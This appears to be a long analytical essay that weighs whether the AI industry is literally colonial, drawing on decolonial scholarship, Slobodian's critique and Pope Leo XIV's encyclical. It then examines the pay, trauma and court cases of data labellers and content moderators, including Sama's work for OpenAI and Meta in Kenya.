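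A mining concession that Lobengula granted in 1888 is a much closer parallel to the "Accept" button than a threat shouted at strangers. He put his mark to it in return for rifles and a monthly payment. Rhodes's agents had promised aloud to keep the mining small, but the written text omitted those promises, and the company later relied on the concession to claim far more than Lobengula thought he had granted. He wanted something, received part of it and misunderstood what he was giving up, which is similar to what happens online.

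### From individual users to whole countries

Most decolonial writing on AI focuses more on people already disadvantaged by colonial rule than on ordinary internet users. An influential early example, *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), describes "algorithmic coloniality", the survival of colonial patterns of power in how people build and use algorithms. It sorts the resulting harms into oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png at the University of Oxford.

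Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems help keep one social group below another. Hate speech detection software, for instance, has flagged the everyday language of Black and queer people as toxic.

Mohamed and colleagues use "algorithmic exploitation" to mean that an institution takes unfair advantage of people, often people who are already marginalised. They cite Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. Researchers use the term "ethics dumping" for exporting practices that would be unacceptable or illegal at home. Mohamed and colleagues say the company meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. That sequence fits Nigeria but not Kenya, whose election took place nine months after the American election of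 2016, in which the company had already worked for Donald Trump's campaign. Kenya may well have suffered from weak data protection anyway.

Algorithmic dispossession happens when rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. At the 2019 summit of the G20, a group of large economies, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they felt it ignored their concerns. This is a strange example of dispossession, since the three governments were asked to give something up and were able to refuse. The many poorer countries with no seat at the G20 would be a better example.

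Mohamed and colleagues propose three remedies. They want engineers to adopt a "critical technical practice", examining their own assumptions and power while they design a system instead of adding an ethics review at the end. They also want "reverse tutelage", in which the people at the centre learn from those at the edge. For example, when users exposed the faults of a system that scored comments for toxicity, its developers documented improvements in later versions. Finally, they want communities to be strong enough to contest or reverse the systems that affect them, and mention groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation.

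A well-meaning AI company could adopt these reforms, but someone who thought DeepMind was literally a colonial power would want more than engineers who listen more carefully. *Decolonial AI* is also milder about long-term dangers than much later criticism. It criticises the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 meeting, for focusing on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence without recognising that people in conflict zones in developing countries feel threats to peace first. Mohamed and colleagues call both issues critical, but they want social safety considered alongside technical safety. They also warn against dividing the world too neatly into the powerful and the oppressed.

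Muldoon and Wu give history a larger causal role. Quijano's "colonial matrix of power" has four linked parts: control of the economy, authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and people's sense of themselves. Muldoon and Wu concentrate on the economy and knowledge. They follow what they call the colonial supply chain of AI from the mines, through data work (labelling and filtering the material used to train AI), to the finished product. They argue that the burdens fall mostly on the Global South while the profits go to Western companies.

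One rough test of whether the AI industry is literally colonial is where its data work and mining take place. Muldoon and Wu report that, outside the United States, the largest concentrations of online data workers are in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines, all of which foreign empires once ruled. Companies looking for cheap labour would have gone to some of these places anyway. But British and American rule is also the reason so many people in India, Kenya and the Philippines can do office work in English, and colonial rule is part of the reason their wages are low. Some cases don't fit this pattern. Many data workers live in the United States, and one of the worst cases of mining pollution that Muldoon and Wu mention is at Bayan Obo in China, where Chinese companies do the mining.

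In *Data Rich*, an interview published before the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, the journalist Karen Hao (2026), who wrote *Empire of AI*, criticises the habit of calling countries in the Global South "data rich". The phrase suggests that a country with little capital can gain a place in the AI industry by offering its people's data. Hao thinks it invites an old kind of trade, in which raw material leaves a poor country and comes back as a product that the country has to pay for. Economists and activists call this pattern extractivism when little of the processing or profit stays in the country. Hao sympathises with governments that accept the bargain, because colonial rule left many of them with little else to offer.

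Hao's alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. It had a large archive of recordings in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policies had nearly wiped out, but too few fluent speakers had time to transcribe them. It built its own speech recognition tool, consulted the community throughout and refused to give the data to large technology companies. The example shows that a small organisation can keep control of its data and still build a useful system. It doesn't show that small organisations could produce the most capable general models, but Hao doubts that most countries should try to.

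Hao also connects the colonial argument to extinction. In Hao's account, empires take resources and labour, control what people know and claim a civilising mission. AI companies likewise present themselves as the good empire and say they must control the technology because a "bad actor" who got it first might destroy humanity. Companies do argue this way, but the argument works only if somebody else would build the dangerous system anyway. The usual defence of the executives who signed the 2023 statement depends on the same assumption.

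Hao had earlier limited the comparison, writing in MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) that to say the AI industry repeats colonial violence would diminish the depth of past traumas. Hao thereby concedes a good deal to anyone who thinks "colonial" is a metaphor.

### What empires were actually like

Slobodian's *Digital Bandung* attacks the word "empire", though Slobodian shares much of the critics' politics. Slobodian thinks the word expresses reasonable shock at the power of a few American companies and can rouse people against that power. But most historians use "empire" for a large, expanding state that rules different peoples in different ways, and most consider such states extinct. Chartered companies such as Rhodes's often moved in first, but governments usually followed, and empire became mainly a project of states. On this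 view, calling Google an empire is harmless but explains very little.

Slobodian also thinks tech critics misunderstand how empires ruled, imagining a central power that takes everything by force and gives nothing back. In practice, colonial rule depended on compradors, local intermediaries who found goods for the colonisers or governed on their behalf. It also involved exchange, though on very unequal terms. Silver from Potosí in Bolivia mattered partly because China wanted silver and had little interest in most other European goods.

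Users of digital services also get something in return. People enjoy streaming videos, listening to people they admire and skipping a trip to the shops, and it would be condescending to attribute all of this to addiction or ignorance. Many users also share in the profits, since more than half of Americans have money in the stock market, directly or through pensions and funds, and technology companies make up a large part of that market. Slobodian suggests that these users resemble "creoles", who were both exploited and beneficiaries, more than conquered natives.

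These objections are in tension with each other. If real empires worked through local partners and offered goods that people wanted, as Lobengula wanted the rifles, then an industry with local partners and enjoyable products is more like an empire than the critics' crude picture of colonialism suggested. Pleasure and exchange therefore count against that picture, but they are much weaker evidence that the AI industry isn't colonial.

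The point about shareholders is more damaging, but only to the bold form of data colonialism. A retired teacher in Ohio whose pension depends on Microsoft shares is hard to describe as colonised. But Slobodian limits this argument to "we, in the Global North", and most data workers in Kenya own no part of the companies they work for. If anything, the argument strengthens Muldoon and Wu's version, in which people in rich countries benefit. *Critiques of Data Colonialism*, a 2024 book chapter, similarly objects that the concept can blur the difference between Western consumers and data workers in former colonies.

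That leaves Slobodian's claim that capitalism can explain the facts without reference to empire. Companies look for cheap labour, free raw material and weak regulation wherever they can find them. *Theorising Digital Dispossession* similarly would describe the taking of data as dispossession within capitalism. This explains why Cambridge Analytica went to Nigeria, but not why Nigeria was already poorer than Britain and had weaker protection. Any explanation of that has to include colonial rule.

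In their reply, published on 1 December 2026, Couldry and Mejias agree with Slobodian that capitalism still organises the world economy, and say they are tracing the colonial continuities that led to its present stage. They add that the present is not a mere copy of the past. But they still insist that data colonialism is more than a compelling metaphor and is the most accurate description of what AI companies do. They also think it is crucial to distinguish "empire" from "colonialism". This distinction helps them because much of Slobodian's history concerns how states governed territory, and Couldry and Mejias's two principles require neither a state nor a territory.

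In their 2021 article, Couldry and Mejias argue against explanations that rely on capitalism alone. They draw on the historian Sven Beckert, who argues that slavery and colonialism were at the core of capitalism's history, not a primitive stage that it outgrew. Plantation owners developed methods of managing labour, and colonial resources supplied European industry. If the two systems developed together, an account of one that omits the other is incomplete. This is a good reason to study colonial history, but it doesn't make every later act of capitalist appropriation colonial. Factory work also developed alongside the cotton trade, and few people would call a modern car plant colonial for that reason.

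The literal reading is hardest to defend on the question of violence. Segura and Waisbord, two researchers on Latin America, objected that the methods of data collection are not colonial because they involve no brutal physical force. Couldry and Mejias answer that colonisers gradually replaced force with law, science and record-keeping, so the lack of force today "merely confirms" how many means colonisers have. This answer is too convenient, since colonial clerks could call for soldiers when the paperwork failed. And if the absence of violence confirms the theory, it is hard to say what evidence could count against it. Elsewhere in the article they give a better answer, listing the smaller role of violence as a real difference from the past. But this makes the claim that today's data collection is on a par with the original conquests much harder to sustain.

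### Which colonialism?

A smaller exchange in 2026 was about how scholars should use colonial history if they use it. In *Uneven Datafication*, Azadeh Akbari (2026) of Goethe University Frankfurt observes that companies and states turn life into data differently in different places. Akbari argues that they divide the world into new territories, from people's bodies to data centres in space, and treat some populations as worth more than others. Large technology companies and rich economies then capture most of the value of the data and labour from poorer regions. Akbari sees colonial continuities in all of this but calls it "digital colonial capitalism", which avoids a choice between colonialism and capitalism as the explanation.

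Halpern, in *Uneven development*, accepts the link between data and colonial history but warns against treating that history as uniform. Spain's rule in Peru, Britain's in India and Belgium's in the Congo differed in what the rulers wanted, whom they relied on and what records they kept. Halpern wants scholars to study particular colonial systems and archives, and to find out what later institutions kept, changed or dropped, because colonialism is only a metaphor without that work. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* similarly accuses Couldry and Mejias of treating colonialism as one fixed thing, especially in what they say about China.

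Halpern's kind of work could be done on Kenya, for example. From about 1920 the British authorities there made African men carry the *kipande*, a pass that held their fingerprints and employment record. Mohamed and colleagues mention Kenya's recent digital identity scheme, Huduma Namba, among systems that have raised human rights concerns. A historian could check which laws, registers and official habits survived independence and influenced the new scheme. Whether the answer is many or almost none, it would be more informative than the general statement that surveillance is colonial.

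In *The extended universe of uneven datafication*, another response to Akbari, Sadowski asks about people and places that nobody turns into data. They are a problem for any theory in which the main wrong is taking from people. Chatbots may work badly for speakers of a language with little text online because companies took nothing from them. Colonial governments neglected people as well as exploiting them, so a colonial theory could cover such neglect, but Couldry and Mejias's two principles don't obviously cover it.

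Their theory also leaves out much of what Quijano cared about. Mumford (2022), in *Data colonialism*, calls the concept compelling and useful but finds that it mainly explains the extraction of resources, and explains less about how European knowledge came to pass for objective knowledge. This omission matters for extinction warnings because a theory of stolen data does little to explain why the world listens to some forecasters and ignores others.

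### The Pope's version

The word has since spread beyond universities. Pope Leo XIV used it in his 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and Couldry and Mejias begin their reply to Slobodian with the encyclical. In paragraph 178, as quoted in Fides News Agency's *“Magnifica humanitas” and the risk of the digital age*, Leo writes that entire regions, especially fragile ones with little geopolitical weight, now face the extraction of health records, disease profiles, genetic maps and population data, which he calls the new "rare earths" of power.

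Leo's reasoning is more specific than most uses of the term "colonial". He argues that outsiders often collect health data under the pretext of aid, research or innovation. Whoever controls the health data of a whole people can then shape its markets and decide before others do who will get medicines, investment and protection. Leo wants individuals to regain their data and a say in who uses it and for whose benefit. Otherwise, he writes, the digital age will be "colonial in another form".

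Leo's "otherwise" signals that people can still avoid the outcome he describes. A pope's opinion isn't evidence that this is happening, but one can check the mechanism by finding out who holds the records of a particular vaccination programme and who has earned money from them. Elsewhere in the encyclical, Leo asks for moderate remedies, namely regulation of data ownership and ways to manage data as a shared good. It is somewhat ironic that the warning comes from a pope, since the Requerimiento based Spain's rights in the Americas on a grant from an earlier pope, Alexander VI.

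### What depends on the word

Most complaints about the AI industry do not depend on whether it is colonial. If a company underpays data workers in Nairobi, or a data centre uses up a town's water, the wrong is the same whether the cause is colonialism or ordinary capitalism. The charge that a small group speaks for humanity likewise depends on who spoke and whom they asked. Hao's suspicion that companies use the fear of rogue AI to justify their own control is also reasonable even if colonialism is only an analogy. Colonial history is a good reason to be suspicious of powerful people who claim to be protecting everyone else, but the evidence has to come from how AI companies use the fear, such as the laws they lobby for.

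Claims about what rich countries owe must be based on real history, but they can hold even if no one is a coloniser today. Suppose someone argues that African governments deserve help with computing power because colonial rule left them poor. This argument fails if colonial rule did not contribute to their poverty. It can hold without OpenAI or Google being a colonial power, as long as these companies and their home countries benefit from a disadvantage that colonialism created. Coloniality in Quijano's sense is enough for the argument, and there is much better evidence for it than for a new colonialism on a par with the old.

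The literal reading matters most to people who think reform is pointless. Couldry and Mejias say data colonialism calls for profound change in society, not just the reform of particular corporations. A colonised people is entitled to independence, however kindly it is governed. If AI companies are colonisers in that sense, better pay, clearer consent forms and seats on advisory boards would leave the basic wrong in place. If they are exploitative businesses with too much power, those measures could do a lot of good, together with taxes, competition law and strikes. Slobodian clearly expects more from such ordinary politics, though he would also like to see a digital version of the Non-Aligned Movement.

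Claims about severity also depend on reading "colonial" literally. Colonial conquest destroyed whole societies, and the word gets part of its force from that memory. A critic who argues that present harms should rank above extinction *because* they are colonial assumes a similarity in scale that nobody has demonstrated. The AI industry has caused real suffering, but nothing close to the deaths in sixteenth-century Mexico and Peru. Anyone who wants to compare the industry's harms with a risk of extinction has to estimate how many people they affect and how badly.

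Neither reading changes how likely extinction is, any more than the origins of the idea did.

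## How are the people who label AI's data paid and treated?

Data workers label, rate, filter or write the material that companies use to train and test AI. Critics who call the industry colonial often discuss these workers, because many of them do low-paid work in former colonies for companies based in rich countries. Payslips and medical diagnoses are also easier to check than a claim about coloniality. There is strong evidence that some data workers earn very little and that some have suffered lasting psychological harm, but it is much less clear how many.

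### What data workers do

The oldest kind of data work is labelling. A company that wants a car to recognise pedestrians needs thousands of street scenes in which someone has outlined each pedestrian. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions of where the pedestrians are closer to these outlines. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) mentions other labelling tasks, such as transcribing long stretches of speech and marking the edges of tumours in medical scans.

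Filtering violent or sexual text works in a similar way. A worker reads a passage and marks whether it describes, for example, torture or child abuse. Developers use many of these labeled passages to train a detector to flag new ones. The detector spares other people from reading this material, but workers have to read the examples first.

Training chatbots also requires people to rank answers. In the 2022 paper that described the method behind ChatGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers asked workers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt by preference. In a few minutes, one person ranking nine answers gives the reward model 36 comparisons to learn from (9 × 8 / 2).

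OpenAI used about forty contractors to rate its model's answers. Of the nineteen who answered a demographic survey, more were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American. That complicates the complaint that AI learns its values from Western raters. But OpenAI wrote the instructions defining a good answer, so the model did not simply learn the raters' own preferences.

### The labour behind alignment

Much data work is safety work. A chatbot that refuses to write a child abuse scene does so partly because someone labelled such scenes, and one that admits it doesn't know something may do so because raters preferred that answer. Cunyan Ma, the Brown student who made the map, describes people reading paragraph after paragraph of horrifying text "just to try to train AI to be safe".

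Data labelling is more closely linked to worries about extinction than critics usually notice. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of learning from human comparisons in 2017, partly because they doubted that anyone could write down a complex goal correctly. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements about which of two clips looked better. Companies later used the method on a huge scale, so several people who worried about losing control of AI helped to create much of the demand for ranking work. They didn't set anyone's wages, but the effort to make models behave as intended depends partly on the labour that decolonial critics describe. Whether extinction talk helps to hide that labour is a separate question.

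Alignment depends on this labour less than it did. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against written principles, which replaces many human judgements about harmful content. The original version still had people judge which answers were helpful. Such automation saves workers from reading terrible things but also removes some of their jobs.

### From the AI company to the worker

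AI companies usually hire labelling contractors rather than employ data workers directly. Some contractors employ people in offices, as the San Francisco company Sama does in Nairobi. Others run websites where people work from home and are paid by the task, such as Remotasks and Outlier, both owned by the American company Scale AI.

Ma mapped part of this chain by combining existing databases with a new list of labelling companies' office locations. The map links 13 labelling companies to 141 corporate customers and to sites in 31 countries. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io also traced work and data from 39 African countries through contractors to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records. Most of the contractors were in the United Arab Emirates,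 North America and Europe, and only four were in Africa.

A long chain of contractors makes it hard to tell who is responsible for low pay. The AI company can say it pays the contractor properly, and the contractor can say the client sets the price. People who work by the task have the least protection. The Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former freelancers for Scale AI and found that the company routinely delayed or cancelled payments, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts. Scale told the newspaper that such delays were very rare. Thirty-six interviews are too few to settle the disagreement without Scale's payment records.

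### A family in Venezuela

*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), the opening of a book on data work, describes a family at the far end of the AI supply chain. María was an administrative technician and Rogelio a computer science teacher. They had left for Colombia during Venezuela's economic crisis, lost their incomes there when the pandemic began, and returned to Venezuela. A friend told them about Remotasks and another platform, Hive.

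Their 13-year-old son tried Hive first, labelling cars, signs and buildings on an old computer the government had given to schoolchildren. After a while he had earned 18 cents. Rogelio then made just over $2 on his first day and transferred it to PayPal to check that the money was real. Soon the whole family was working. The children, whose schools had closed, specialised in road images, while María identified supermarket products and Rogelio labelled warehouse items.

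The family's best day was in December 2020, when they earned $20 from a Hive task called "Beast Mode", labelling objects in apartments filmed from ground level. Early in 2021, Hive stopped offering that task, pay for its other tasks fell sharply, and Remotasks ended its hourly wage. By the summer, the family was earning less on Hive than the $5 a week workers needed to withdraw any money. María and Rogelio told Posada that they were grateful for the earlier income but could not go on like this.

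The $20 record was for a whole household, and some of the people who earned it were children. Clients who bought labelled road images would have had little way of knowing who labelled them.

Posada's research combines interviews with 38 data workers, an analysis of web traffic to the platforms, and the instructions that clients gave to annotators. Traffic data can show that an unexpected number of visitors come from Venezuela, but not what they earn. The instructions show what clients want done, and the interviews explain why a computer science teacher would label warehouse shelves for a couple of dollars. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* that the pandemic forced Posada to do everything remotely. The study could therefore reach only people with a working internet connection.

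Posada calls the arrangement "platform extractivism" and connects it to longer histories of colonial power. The extraction is clear in this family's story, since the platforms got skilled work for pay that only a desperate person would accept and left when it suited them. The colonial connection is less clear, because Venezuela won its independence from Spain two centuries ago and its recent collapse had more immediate causes, including falling oil prices, bad government and later American sanctions. Coloniality may help explain why Venezuela depended so heavily on oil, but the platforms would have found cheap workers in any country with an educated population and a failed currency.

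### What happened to $12.50 an hour

In the most famous case, OpenAI paid Sama from late 2021 to label examples of violent, sexual and hateful text so that it could build a detector for such text into ChatGPT. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported this in January 2023, drawing on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, as Business Today also reports. According to TIME, the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Their share of the contract price was therefore:

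- **Lowest-paid workers:** 1.32 / 12.50 = 0.106, or about 11%
- **Highest-paid workers:** 2.00 / 12.50 = 0.16, or 16%

Sama told TIME that the $12.50 also covered buildings, equipment, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers, so the other 84 to 89% was not all profit. It also said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, which would be 12 to 30% of the $12.50. Workers described reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70.

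A low share does not by itself prove exploitation, because many labour-intensive businesses charge clients several times what a junior worker takes home. Still, paying more would have cost very little. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Paying every worker $1.32 more for each of those hours would have doubled the lowest wage and cost about $21,000 before tax. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI the same month the article appeared.

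The project was small. TIME counted about three dozen workers, who would have used up 16,000 hours in about ten weeks if they all worked 45 hours a week. It was one short contract, and journalists looked into it partly because its content was unusually gruesome, yet critics often treat it as typical of the whole industry.

Sama then began a separate project for OpenAI, collecting and labelling images, some of them illegal under American law. It soon cancelled all its work for OpenAI. Sama said it was concerned about the content, but employees heard that the real reason was bad publicity from an earlier TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*.

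Sama has shrunk a good deal since then. In January 2023 it announced that it would stop content moderation (removing forbidden posts from social media) and cut about 200 jobs, but it kept labelling data for Meta, Facebook's parent company (Context, *Meta’s main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa*). In April 2026 it announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after a Meta contract ended and it failed to persuade the client to keep the work there (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

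### Damage to mental health

Naftali Wambalo, a worker quoted in Business Today, came to hate sex after constantly viewing sexual material on the job. OpenAI responded that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, that workers had access to counselling, and that they could refuse an assignment without penalty. Workers disputed how much of this help existed in practice.

Clinical evidence also comes from a lawsuit that former Facebook moderators brought against Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of them, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) across the group, and judged about four in five cases to be severe or extremely severe. These were formal diagnoses that a court can examine. But the people assessed had volunteered, had a claim for compensation, and in many cases had fled wars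 or lost their jobs. Without a comparison group, it is difficult to say how much of the trauma came from the videos they moderated.

Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University in Britain surveyed just over 200 content moderators who were not selected through a lawsuit. Over a quarter showed moderate to severe psychological distress, a far smaller share than in the Nairobi group. Distress was higher among those who saw disturbing material more often, as one would expect if the material itself does harm. But the survey covered only one point in time and would not include people who had already left because of the work. Supportive colleagues seemed to reduce the effect, which suggests that employers can limit the harm.

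Workers have also studied these conditions themselves through the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR started in 2024 with two German research institutions. The inquiry pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces and lets them decide what to ask. Fasica Gebrekidan, who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, collected former colleagues' accounts of trauma and drug dependency. Workers will tell a former colleague things they would not tell a visiting academic, especially if they have signed confidentiality agreements. But someone who has been through the same ordeal is likely to look for others who suffered, so the inquiry is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

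This work also traumatizes people in rich countries. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators. That agreement came less than two years after the first of them sued, while moderators in Kenya have waited longer.

### The Kenyan court cases

Most of the Kenyan litigation concerns people who moderated Facebook, not people who labelled data for chatbots. The jobs are similar, and moderators' decisions can help train automatic filters. But a ruling about Facebook's moderators does not establish how OpenAI's labellers were paid or treated, so critics should distinguish between the two groups.

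Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions. A larger case followed in March 2023, after Sama closed its moderation centre. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* timeline, the dismissed workers alleged that the redundancies were a punishment for organising, and that Meta told Majorel, the Luxembourg-based company that took over the work, not to hire anyone from Sama. The case began with 43 people and grew to about 185.

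In the companies' main defence, Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya provisionally rejected this, holding that Meta was their "true employer". Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) called the ruling probably the first of its kind in the world. Foxglove is a British organisation that supports the moderators, but it is right that the ruling threatens outsourcing, because a company gains much less by outsourcing moderation if it is the legal employer of everyone who does the work.

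Ongaya's temporary order required the companies to keep the moderators' jobs open and pay them until a full hearing, according to NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators*. It also required Meta to provide psychiatric and psychological care, as *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* reports. The workers later complained that they had not been paid. Another judge, Nduma Nderi, found that the companies had taken steps they believed to be lawful and were not in contempt of court, according to DW's *Kenya*.

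Mediation began in August 2023 and failed within months. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that in September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear the moderators' claims. The moderators had earned about $414 a month, and their lawyers asked for $1.6 billion, or around $8.6 million each. Because this figure is an opening demand, it is not a reliable measure of the harm.

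The delays continued over the next two years. In February 2026, Nderi postponed rulings in both cases, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which lists the accusations as human trafficking, unfair dismissal, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity. In April, the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, renewed its call for compensation in November, and *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a continuing legal fight over whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. In another case, 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

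Another case concerns the people whom moderation should protect. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray between 2020 and 2022. The father of one of them, Abrham Meareg, was a chemistry professor who was followed home and shot in November 2021, three weeks after a Facebook post first incited people against him. Meta had outsourced the review of Facebook content to Sama in Nairobi. Kenya's High Court accepted the case because this review was under way there when the petition arrived, and it was due to hear arguments about new evidence on 12 November 2026, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*.

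Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that it has in effect taken Meta's side. *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that when Sama was in court, the company took the matter to the president. This fits Slobodian's description of empires that ruled through local partners. Formal jobs are scarce in Kenya, so many voters may also want the government to side with these companies.

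### How many data workers there are

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did some kind of online gig work. That range is wide, and it includes designers, translators and programmers as well as annotators, so it is little help in estimating how many people label data for AI.

Much of the confusion comes from counting accounts instead of workers. Otto Kässi, Vili Lehdonvirta and Fabian Stephany estimated in 2021 that online labour platforms had 163 million registered profiles. Fewer than 20 million of them had ever found work, and only a few million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. The labelling company Appen has advertised a crowd of more than a million people, most of whom cannot have been working at the same time. Sama, by contrast, puts its workers on a payroll. It cut 200 jobs in January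 2023, or 3% of its staff, which implies a total of somewhat under 7,000.

Estimates of the number of data workers also vary for other reasons. One person may have accounts on several platforms, and a family such as María and Rogelio's may share an account. In *Ghostcrafting AI* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025), some Bangladeshi workers describe using borrowed identities and software that hides their location to pass as Americans. Clients also make workers sign confidentiality agreements, and contractors rarely publish lists of customers. Millions of people have done some data work, but it is not known how many depend on it for a living.

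Without a count of data workers, nobody can draw a random sample, so nobody knows what a typical worker earns. Interviewers find people through unions, lawyers, training centres, online groups and friends of earlier interviewees. Journalists look for bad cases because exposing them is part of their job. These methods tend to miss contented workers, who have little reason to contact a reporter, but they can also miss workers who are too afraid of being fired to talk. Actual conditions could therefore be better or worse than those reported.

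Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, tries to avoid this problem by rating companies instead of sampling workers. It gives each company up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, for a maximum of ten. In 2023 it rated fifteen online work platforms, including Appen, Remotasks and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and none came close to full marks. Fairwork awards a point only when it has evidence that a company meets the standard. A low score may therefore mean that conditions are bad or that the company did not show that they were good, so the scores do not measure how workers are treated on average.

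### Better than the alternatives?

Defenders of outsourcing say that critics compare wages in Nairobi with wages in San Francisco, when the workers' real alternatives are in Nairobi. This argument has some merit. According to BigDATAwire, the BBC estimated in 2018 that about three quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a poor settlement where about half the people had no job. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also tested an earlier Sama programme in a randomised trial. They found in 2021 that people offered training and a job referral did better in work and earnings than people offered neither. Because the offers were assigned at random, the trial is stronger evidence on this question than interviews. But it came before the ChatGPT contract, and earnings do not measure how reading descriptions of child abuse affects workers.

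The Post Millennial multiplied the lowest OpenAI-related wage at Sama into about $2,851 a year and compared it with a Kenyan "national average" of $1,979. The comparison is poor because $1,979 is close to Kenya's economic output per person, which averages in children and the unemployed and isn't a wage. TIME used a more suitable benchmark, the legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour. The lowest-paid labellers took home less than that, though part of the gap may be tax.

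Many workers want these jobs. Rahman and Sultana spent eight months with platform workers in Bangladesh and interviewed 34 of them, including 15 who had done data annotation. People in poor communities with little schooling often saw online work as a prestigious technology job. They rented computers by the hour in cyber cafés and followed YouTube tutorials in languages they barely knew. The same people reported low and unreliable pay, rating systems that punished them for taking a break, and clients who threatened legal action if they showed anyone their work. The researchers found most participants through training centres, NGOs and personal contacts, so participants were probably more ambitious than the workforce as a whole.

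The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative if the stronger side uses the other's desperation to keep nearly all of the gain. For example, someone who sells a bottle of water to a stranger dying of thirst in exchange for their house has helped the stranger but also exploited them. The defence based on local wages answers the charge that data work leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be, but not the charge that OpenAI could have doubled the lowest pay for about $21,000 and chose not to ask whether it should.

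It also fails for people who had good jobs before. Rogelio had taught computer science. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former Facebook moderator in Nairobi, under the name Wabe, who had taught science to university students. The industry could hire these educated people for low pay because a crisis or a war had made their old work impossible.

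### Doctors and lawyers

As chatbots have improved, labeling has shifted from tasks almost anyone can do, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, towards tasks that require expertise, such as finding a model's mistakes in a contract or a diagnosis. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators while planning to hire many more specialists. Mercor, an American company that recruits experts to train AI, said that year that its contractors earned about $85 an hour on average, more than forty times what the best-paid workers on the ChatGPT project took home.

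Even skilled workers in rich countries can be poorly paid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that people working through Outlier in Portugal, Germany, Britain, the United States and Argentina were mostly not paid for training and meetings. Counting those hours, a language specialist in Portugal estimated the real rate at about $4 an hour, and an American worker at less than $5, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. In the interview with Hendrix, Posada argues that gig-style terms have begun to reach doctors and lawyers. Coloniality alone is therefore a weaker explanation for bad conditions, since workers in the United States are underpaid too. But the Portuguese specialist, unlike Rogelio, can usually find other work and has a welfare state to fall back on.

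The same shift could leave many Southern workers with no data work. When Sama lost the Meta contract in April 2026, the 1,108 people in Nairobi no longer faced the bad conditions, but they also lost their pay. The lawsuits and most of the decolonial writing are meant to make AI companies treat their data workers better, which does little for people those companies no longer need.

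## Who bears the cost of AI's minerals, water and power?

AI also depends on mines, power stations and data centres, which can harm the people who live near them. In *Artificial intelligence colonialism* (2025), Salvador Regilme, a political scientist at Leiden University, treats this harm and the exploitation of data workers as parts of one system. Regilme argues that AI enriches an elite, mostly in the Global North, while the Global South supplies cheap labour and raw materials and hosts data centres that use large amounts of power and damage ecosystems already strained by climate change. Regilme calls this digital colonialism but proposes a fairly moderate remedy, governance that protects workers and ecosystems and spreads the benefits more evenly.

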